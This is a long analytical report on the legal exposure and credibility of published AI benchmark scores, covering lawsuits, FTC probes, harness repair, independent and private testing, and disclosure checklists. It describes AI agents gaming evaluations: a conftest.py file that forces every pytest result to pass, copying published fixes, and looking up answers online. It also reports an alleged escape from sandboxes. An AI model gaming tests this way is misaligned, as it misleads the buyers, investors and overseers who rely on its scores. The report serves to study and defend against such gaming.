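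Those demonstrations roughly resemble a gamed test, because investors saw the right result without learning how Nate had produced it. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel says his case is the first over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement, so it could show how much exaggeration a court will tolerate. But the alleged gap between 93% and zero is far larger than any known error in a leading company's benchmark scores.

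### Private suits over AI claims

Only seven of the 87 class actions CRA counted accuse a company of misrepresenting how it or someone else tested a product, or what the tests found. Another 67 concern demand for AI products or the revenue expected from them, which fits the evidence that investors in established companies care more about sales than scores. CRA's example of a testing case is Evolv, which makes security scanners. Investors allege that the public version of an outside report on its technology differed from the private version, and that Evolv did not disclose that it helped shape the public one.

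Courts have demanded specific facts from investors who say an AI system is worse than its maker claimed. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) reviews nine rulings on requests to dismiss such suits, in all of which the judge threw out at least part of the case. Investors in General Motors could not sue over a statement that its Cruise cars were "safer than a human driver", because they had described erratic driving by the cars without comparing it with human driving. But employees told investors in GigaCloud that manual work lay behind what the company had called complex AI software, and the judge found this specific enough.

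Two shareholder suits from 2026 relate more closely to the leading models. In October, an investor sued Google's parent company, alleging that it had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro as on track despite disappointing training results, according to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*. That suit concerns results the company allegedly hid, not scores it published. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes an August suit over Microsoft's statements about the success of its AI products.

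### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026, but nothing public indicates that it is looking at benchmark scores. On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC confirmed that the subpoenas concern possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

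The subpoenas cover documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. They also cover marketing materials, according to Curi's source. Those could include launch pages with benchmark scores, so the FTC may get evidence about performance claims even if it was looking for something else. It would then only need to decide that the claims mattered to customers and lacked support.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) also reports, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

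Other recent consumer cases also focus on safety. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading users about how safe its chatbot is. In November, four nonprofit groups sued five AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that suit, opens by describing AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's protected environments and hacked an outside website.

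### Four invented cases

Suppose a listed company reports in January that its agent solved 400 of the 500 tasks on a public benchmark, a score of 80%. The agent solved them without using any exploit. In April, researchers publish an exploit that earns full marks on the same benchmark without solving any tasks. An investor's fraud claim would probably fail because the January statement was true and courts judge a statement by the facts at the time. A prospectus that quoted the score would also have been accurate.

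The company's position is slightly weaker if it still advertises the 80% in May, because it is then making the claim again and the FTC could ask whether its evidence is good enough by then. Records of the run would help because reviewers could search them for the exploit. Without records, a company might be unable to show that its claim is true, even if it is. That would hurt it more with the FTC than in a fraud suit, where the investor has to prove that the statement was misleading.

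Now suppose the company found, before publishing its 80% score, that its agent had copied the published fix on 75 of the 400 tasks it passed. Staff blocked the leak and reran those tasks, and the agent solved 30. The company therefore knows that 71% (355 out of 500) is a better estimate, but it publishes 80% without a note.

The company could argue that the official harness did award 80%. This might defend the number, but probably not the impression it gives, and the staff's report would be strong evidence that the company knew of the problem. The company would have a better chance on materiality. Nine points on one test among dozens may not matter to investors in a large company, but they could if the nearest rival scored 75% and the company had built its launch around being first. In a prospectus, the same error could make the company liable even if its managers had never seen the report.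 The FTC would have the simplest case, because the company's own rerun contradicts its advertisement.

In another version, the company publishes 80% with a footnote saying that the model may have memorised a subset of the tasks. The footnote leaves out how many tasks the company flagged, which readers need to work out the worst case. If the company flagged 100 of the 500 tasks and the agent passed them all, the agent also passed 300 of the other 400, so its score on the clean tasks is 75%. If the company flagged 300 tasks, the clean score could be as low as 50%.

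Such notes can protect a company or expose it to a suit. General Motors had consistently explained that its "fully driverless" cars still used remote operators, so it defeated a claim that the phrase was misleading. But CRA counted 24 suits over risk disclosures, a category that includes claims that a company described a problem as hypothetical after it had happened. If a company already has evidence of memorisation, "may have memorised" is therefore riskier than "we found signs of memorisation". A footnote is also less useful to customers if it is hard to find, like Meta's small print about Llama 4, or if salespeople quote the score without it.

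Finally, suppose the 80% comes from an internal test that nobody outside the company can check. Keeping a test secret is not fraud, and it makes a private suit much harder. A judge dismissed investors' claims about Tesla's self-driving statements because the investors lacked specific facts from the time showing that the cars could not do what Tesla had said. Investors in this company would probably need an employee to come forward, as GigaCloud's did.

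Government agencies have an advantage here because they can demand the test before they sue. The FTC would want to know how many tasks it included, who marked them and whether they resembled customers' work. If the company tested its agent on 20 tasks of its own choosing and advertised that it "completes 80% of office work", the evidence would be far too weak to support the claim. If it said only that the agent scored 80% on an internal test, the FTC might have little to object to.

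### Whether the April result changes what a company can be said to know

The Berkeley result matters most in law when the parties dispute what a company knew. Before April 2026, a company could plausibly say it had trusted a well-known benchmark's harness. Since then, public evidence has shown that several of those harnesses accept empty work. An investor could argue that a company quoting a score from one of them without checking its own runs is ignoring an obvious danger, which is close to the definition of recklessness.

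The SEC's charges against Kubient's audit chair give this argument some support. According to the law firm Fenwick, an employee warned him about the fabricated reports, and the SEC charged him partly because he did not investigate whether the customers had ever provided data. On this reasoning, a company can be at fault for choosing not to investigate. The argument is stronger under the FTC's rule, because adequate evidence could now include a check for cheating.

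But the warning at Kubient concerned particular reports, while the Berkeley team showed only that an agent could cheat. A judge comparing explanations would probably find it more likely that a company believed its run was honest than that it knowingly published a false score. Because the Berkeley result was public, the company could also argue that investors already knew the test was exploitable and had allowed for it in the price. This is only a partial defence, since investors did not know whether the company's own agent had cheated.

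The April result alone is therefore unlikely to prove that a company knew its score was wrong. It would count for more alongside evidence about the company's own model, such as Cursor's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 often copied published fixes. If a company then repeated an old score for the same model without checking whether the model could also find published fixes in the company's own runs, it would be harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

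Companies have a reason not to search their records for cheating, because a search may create evidence that they knew a score was too high. A company that never looks can say it didn't know. Treating wilful blindness as recklessness removes some of that advantage. The FTC's rule and section 11 go further, because a company can break the FTC's rule without knowing that its claim is wrong, and can owe damages under section 11 for an honest mistake.

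## What would make a published score credible

None of the four main proposals would make a published score credible on its own, because each addresses only some of the unrelated reasons that scores go wrong. For example, repairing a harness doesn't fix broken tasks, and an independent tester can still use a test whose answers the model has memorised.

| Remedy | Harness exploits | Copied or memorised answers | Broken tasks | Favourable settings |
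|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the harness | Removes known ones | Can block copying, but not memory | No effect | No effect |
| Have an outsider run the test | Helps if the outsider looks for them | Can block copying, but not memory | No effect | Removes the company's choice |
| Write new tasks or keep them private | No effect | Helps until the tasks leak | Makes them harder for outsiders to find | No effect |
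| Publish the evidence | Lets readers check | Lets readers check | Lets readers check | Lets readers check |

### Repairing the harness

One round of patches cut the hack rate by more than half on only four of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues had broken, because BenchJack found new ways to exploit the rest.

The SWE-bench Verified exploit shows why a patch may not be enough. The harness checks an agent's work with pytest, a standard program for running Python tests. Pytest automatically loads any conftest.py file it finds in the project, which lets programmers adjust how their tests run. Before grading, the harness restores a known set of test files but leaves any files the agent has added. An agent can therefore add a nine-line conftest.py that changes every result to a pass.

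The benchmark's maintainers could delete such files before marking. That would stop this exploit, but the agent's code would still run alongside the tests and could alter the results in another way. A lasting fix would move the pass-or-fail decision somewhere the agent's code cannot reach. This is difficult for SWE-bench because its tests have to run the agent's code to check it.

The team put the four benchmarks that responded to the first round (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) through three rounds of attack and repair. The hack rate fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. According to the team, benchmarks that stayed secure kept the agent well separated from the marking, gave the same mark for the same work every time, and read the agent's output in a fixed format.

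These results probably make the method look better than it is, because the team chose the four benchmarks after seeing that one round of patches had worked on them. It is also not obvious beforehand which benchmarks have a sound design. Wang and colleagues list an isolation failure among SWE-bench Pro's main flaws, yet SWE-bench Pro was one of the four they repaired.

A hack rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The team used Claude Code for both the attacks and the repairs, so a type of exploit that Claude Code missed when attacking could also survive its repairs. A better attack already raised OSWorld's hack rate between April and May, and another could raise the repaired version's rate. Even if a hack rate of 10% were reliable, a model could still gain up to 10 points through exploits, which is more than the gap between many rival models.

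Securing the harness would not fix every problem with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and a secure harness would still grade them incorrectly.

### Independent runs

An outside tester can run every model under the same conditions, so no company can choose settings that favor its own model. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified. It cuts off the network and deletes each project's history after the date of the bug report, so that an agent cannot look up the real fix. It also limits every model to 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) of new input and output, and 20 million tokens of text the model has already processed, though models rarely reach these limits. These measures would not stop an agent from planting a conftest.py file, so the tester still has to look for harness exploits.

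Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. It calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points and probably changes it far less. OpenAI and Anthropic have also left out tasks, using 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 respectively. A model that passed 358 of 477 tasks would score 75.1%, or 71.6% if the missing 23 counted as failures. Readers therefore need to know the number of tasks as well as the percentage.

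An independent score can also be too low. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested the main models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Epoch AI recorded the upgrade in a public change log, so readers can avoid comparing scores from before and after it.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, covers more tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) write in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they built it because comparable results hardly existed. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had previously been used to test four or more of the selected models in the same scaffold. They did 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, and published all the logs.

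The team used a language model to help read the logs for four benchmarks and found two problems that the pass rates alone would not have revealed. Agents had searched for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. One scaffold had also leaked data to the agent, which invalidated some of the team's own results, so the team dropped them.

HAL later badly underestimated a model on CORE-Bench, one of its tests, which asks an agent to reproduce scientific papers' results from their code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the HAL team published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own scaffold. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, especially after he fixed a few grading errors. After three days checking his results, the team declared the benchmark solved. Using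 the same scaffold for every model is fair only if it suits them all about equally well.

Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan (2026), from HAL's team, argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that a benchmark remains useful after scores approach the maximum. Researchers can still use it to study shortcuts, reliability and cost, and to find out how much of a result comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

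Artificial Analysis keeps up with new models more quickly. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of tasks and attempts, the marking method and the weight for each of the nine tests in its main index. Scores still depend heavily on the effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task.

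Testing the newest models has also become expensive. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each of FrontierCode 2.0's 132 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at its top setting, and at that rate the three attempts would cost about $17,700 for one model on one test. HAL's entire study cost little more than twice as much. Testers may respond by making fewer attempts, which makes scores less certain, or by accepting money and computing credits from companies with an interest in the results.

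### Who pays the testers

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that many evaluators are less independent than they appear. He examines AEF-1, a standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, and says the forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through donors and former jobs. He reads the standard's employment check as missing people who recently left an AI company, consulted for one or have a job offer from one. Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Their donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

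Access may influence evaluators as much as money does. An evaluator who needs early access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot prevent this. The gaps he identifies show what the standard permits, but they are not evidence that a particular evaluator has changed a result.

Artificial Analysis has its own ties to industry. Its Cyber Index, which tests how well agents find and fix software vulnerabilities, uses some benchmarks that partners contributed. Artificial Analysis (2026) names IBM, Nvidia, Vercel and Collinear AI as launch partners. IBM and Nvidia also make AI models, so they could help build a test on which their own products compete.

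Academic projects also take help from companies. Scale AI, which makes SWE-bench Pro, gave computing credits to the Berkeley-led benchmark FrontierCS 2, and some Scale AI staff are among the authors. The authors disclose both. Such support is hard to avoid when a test needs many hours of computing, but published logs let sceptics check the work whoever paid for it, so they have less need to trust the tester.

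### Private and newly written tests

Newly written tasks have no public answers for a model to copy, and keeping the tasks private prolongs that protection. When it revised its index in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was adding private tests "to prevent gaming". Since October, tests with private tasks or answers have made up 60% of the index.

OpenAI's GDPval relies on new work instead of old bug reports. Outsiders can also run it, so it is easier to trust than a test only OpenAI can run, but wider use makes the answers more likely to become public. Artificial Analysis removed its own version, GDPval-AA, from its main index in October.

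*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the code that researchers released with a paper, deletes the paper's main contribution, and asks an agent to write a replacement that beats the original. Mang and several of his co-authors were on the team that broke the older tests in the April audit.

The design follows much of their advice. The agent works in one sealed-off environment, while a judge holds the scoring program, the final tests and the deleted code in another. The agent's only network access is through a program that passes its work to the judge and its requests to the model. It can submit work any number of times during a five-hour run and gets a practice score each time. At the end it chooses one submission, which the judge scores on cases the agent has not seen.

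Memorisation helps less here than on SWE-bench, because reproducing the original code is not enough to pass. On one task, involving video-generation software, the replacement must run in at most 96% of the original's time while keeping almost the same picture quality. A model that remembers the original still gets a head start. The judge also has to run the agent's code, so a hostile submission might interfere with the marking. Attacking the benchmark with BenchJack would be a useful test of how well the separation works.

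FrontierCS 2's demanding pass mark may make some tasks impossible. Every SWE-bench task comes with a human fix that passes the tests, so at least one solution exists. To pass a FrontierCS 2 task, an agent must beat the authors' own code, so that code does not show that a pass is possible. All 12 agents in the paper failed the same 16 of the 48 tasks, and nobody has yet shown that those 16 can be passed.

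Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58%, or 28 tasks. Each agent tried each task once, so the score has a standard error of about 7 points. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each had 26 passes on the leaderboard in December, too close to Claude for a reliable ranking. Repeating the test would help, but Faisal estimates that a full run of Opus 5.5 costs about $1,000 for the model and $400 for computing.

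Mang and colleagues have also kept more than 100 tasks private. If a model did much worse on those than on equally hard public ones, that would suggest it had learned the public tasks.

Secrecy makes other faults harder to find, because outsiders have to rely on the benchmark's owner to notice and disclose broken tasks. The owner may also sell a competing product, as Cognition does.

A private test can leak even if nobody publishes it. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, point out that every leaderboard entry reveals something about the hidden answers. If a competitor changes one answer and its score goes up, the new answer was right. Enough entries would reveal the whole answer key of a simple test. Testing a model through a company's online service also means sending it the tasks, so the tester has to trust the company not to train on them.

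There is little direct evidence on how long keeping a benchmark private helps. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau (2026)* examined 60 benchmarks to test whether public ones reach their maximum scores sooner than private ones, but only four were private, too few to answer the question.

### Publishing the evidence

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would begin with how people reviewed the benchmark by hand and which tasks they removed. It would also list details that the tests require but the tasks do not mention, such as the function name in the Pylint task. A company with this list could tell whether a model failed because it programmed badly or because it guessed the wrong name.

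The trail would also include what the makers did to limit leaks, how much uncertainty remains, and a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. That score is the most valuable item for an outsider. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests, including CursorBench.

His list concentrates on the quality of the benchmark. Readers also need to know how the test was run, including the scaffold, effort setting and number of attempts. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) found that even researchers often leave out these details. Eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks scored an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older kinds of test. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone, in a single pass, and warns that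 a fully disclosed result can still be unsound.

For the people who build benchmarks, Wang and colleagues have written a checklist of 30 questions in seven groups.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the marking program run outside the agent's environment? |
| Handling of answers | 4 | Does the harness avoid running an answer as code? |
| Language-model judges | 5 | Does the judge's prompt clearly separate the agent's text from the instructions? |
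| Scoring | 5 | Do tasks that crash still count in the total? |
| Marking logic | 3 | Does an agent that gives empty answers score zero on every task? |
| Permissions | 5 | Does the agent get only the internet access it needs? |
| Attack testing | 2 | Has someone tried to break the whole process, from set-up to scoring? |

The question about empty answers takes little work to check, but it needs some judgment because doing nothing is the correct response on some τ-bench tasks. The benchmark's makers could reasonably keep those tasks if they also published the score of an agent that does nothing.

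The checklist may be most useful for private tests. A test's owner could publish answers to all 30 questions without revealing any of the tasks, and could pay an outsider under a confidentiality agreement to confirm the answers. But even perfect answers would give readers little evidence about whether the tasks are fair or whether a model saw them in training.

Some leaderboards already disclose problems beside their scores. *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, a page by the data company Snorkel AI, reports in a note on its Senior SWE-bench leaderboard that there was consistent reward hacking, such as copying fixes from newer software releases, and that five tasks were removed from the score. How a leaderboard treats such tasks changes the result. An agent that passes 40 of 100 tasks but cheats on five of them scores 35% if the leaderboard counts those five as failures and 36.8%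 if it leaves them out of the total.

Publishing full logs would let readers check such decisions, but analysing the logs can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack of Hugging Face by a group of AI agents. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the records, about ten times the cost of all of HAL's runs.

AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an article on the site OpenTools, reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking but produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that rate, 60% of flagged runs would contain no reward hacking. A company that deducted every flagged pass would report too low a score, so people have to review the flags before it corrects the score.

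### Reading Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%

Anthropic's November launch table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Someone considering buying the model or Anthropic's shares can find out quite a lot about this result.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do the tasks involve? | Changing code in real open-source projects |
| How many tasks are there? | 132 |
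| Who owns the test? | Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin |
| What decides the marks? | Tests and a language model that follows a marking guide |
| Which effort settings produced the scores? | Xhigh for Fable 5.2 and Medium for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Has an outsider repeated any of the results? | Yes, Artificial Analysis has for other models |
| How many tasks are broken? | Outsiders cannot check, because the tasks are private |
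| Did the agent copy any fixes? | Outsiders would need the records of the runs |

A buyer should first ask what the percentage means. Cognition gives partial credit, so 49.1% is not a pass rate. It gives zero to any change that fails an essential requirement and scores the rest against a weighted list of criteria. A model could score 49.1% by doing about half the tasks perfectly, or by earning three quarters of the marks on about two thirds of them. The buyer should therefore ask for the share of changes that a maintainer would accept without further work.

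A buyer should also consider the size of the lead, which is eight points. With 132 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 4.4 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 6 points if the two models' results were unrelated, but it is probably smaller because both models tried the same tasks. The lead is therefore some evidence that Fable 5.2 did better. However, the effort settings differed, so a buyer should ask for both scores at a similar cost per task.

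Outside runs give some reason to trust figures from this test. Artificial Analysis used its own scaffold and got 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, within a point of Cognition's figures. This agreement makes it unlikely that Cognition's scores for those two models were invented or came from lucky runs. It does not show that the tasks are sound, since both testers used the same ones, and it does not directly confirm Fable 5.2's score.

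A buyer could still ask Anthropic and Cognition whether the agent had internet access, who searched the runs for copied fixes, how many they found, and which language model judged the work. Cognition may have good reason to keep the full records private, because they would reveal the tasks, but it could publish the number of suspect runs and the score with those runs excluded.

An investor should also ask whether customers could get similar results for less money. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, at about an eighth of the cost per task. Even a genuine lead may bring in few extra sales if customers can get nearly the same results for much less.

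A buyer can get the most relevant evidence by trying both models on private code. An engineering manager might choose 50 bugs that the company's programmers have already fixed, remove the fixes, and have the programmers review the models' work without knowing which model produced it. With 50 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A test of this size can identify a model that fails badly on the company's code, but reliably telling 49% from 41% would take several hundred tasks.
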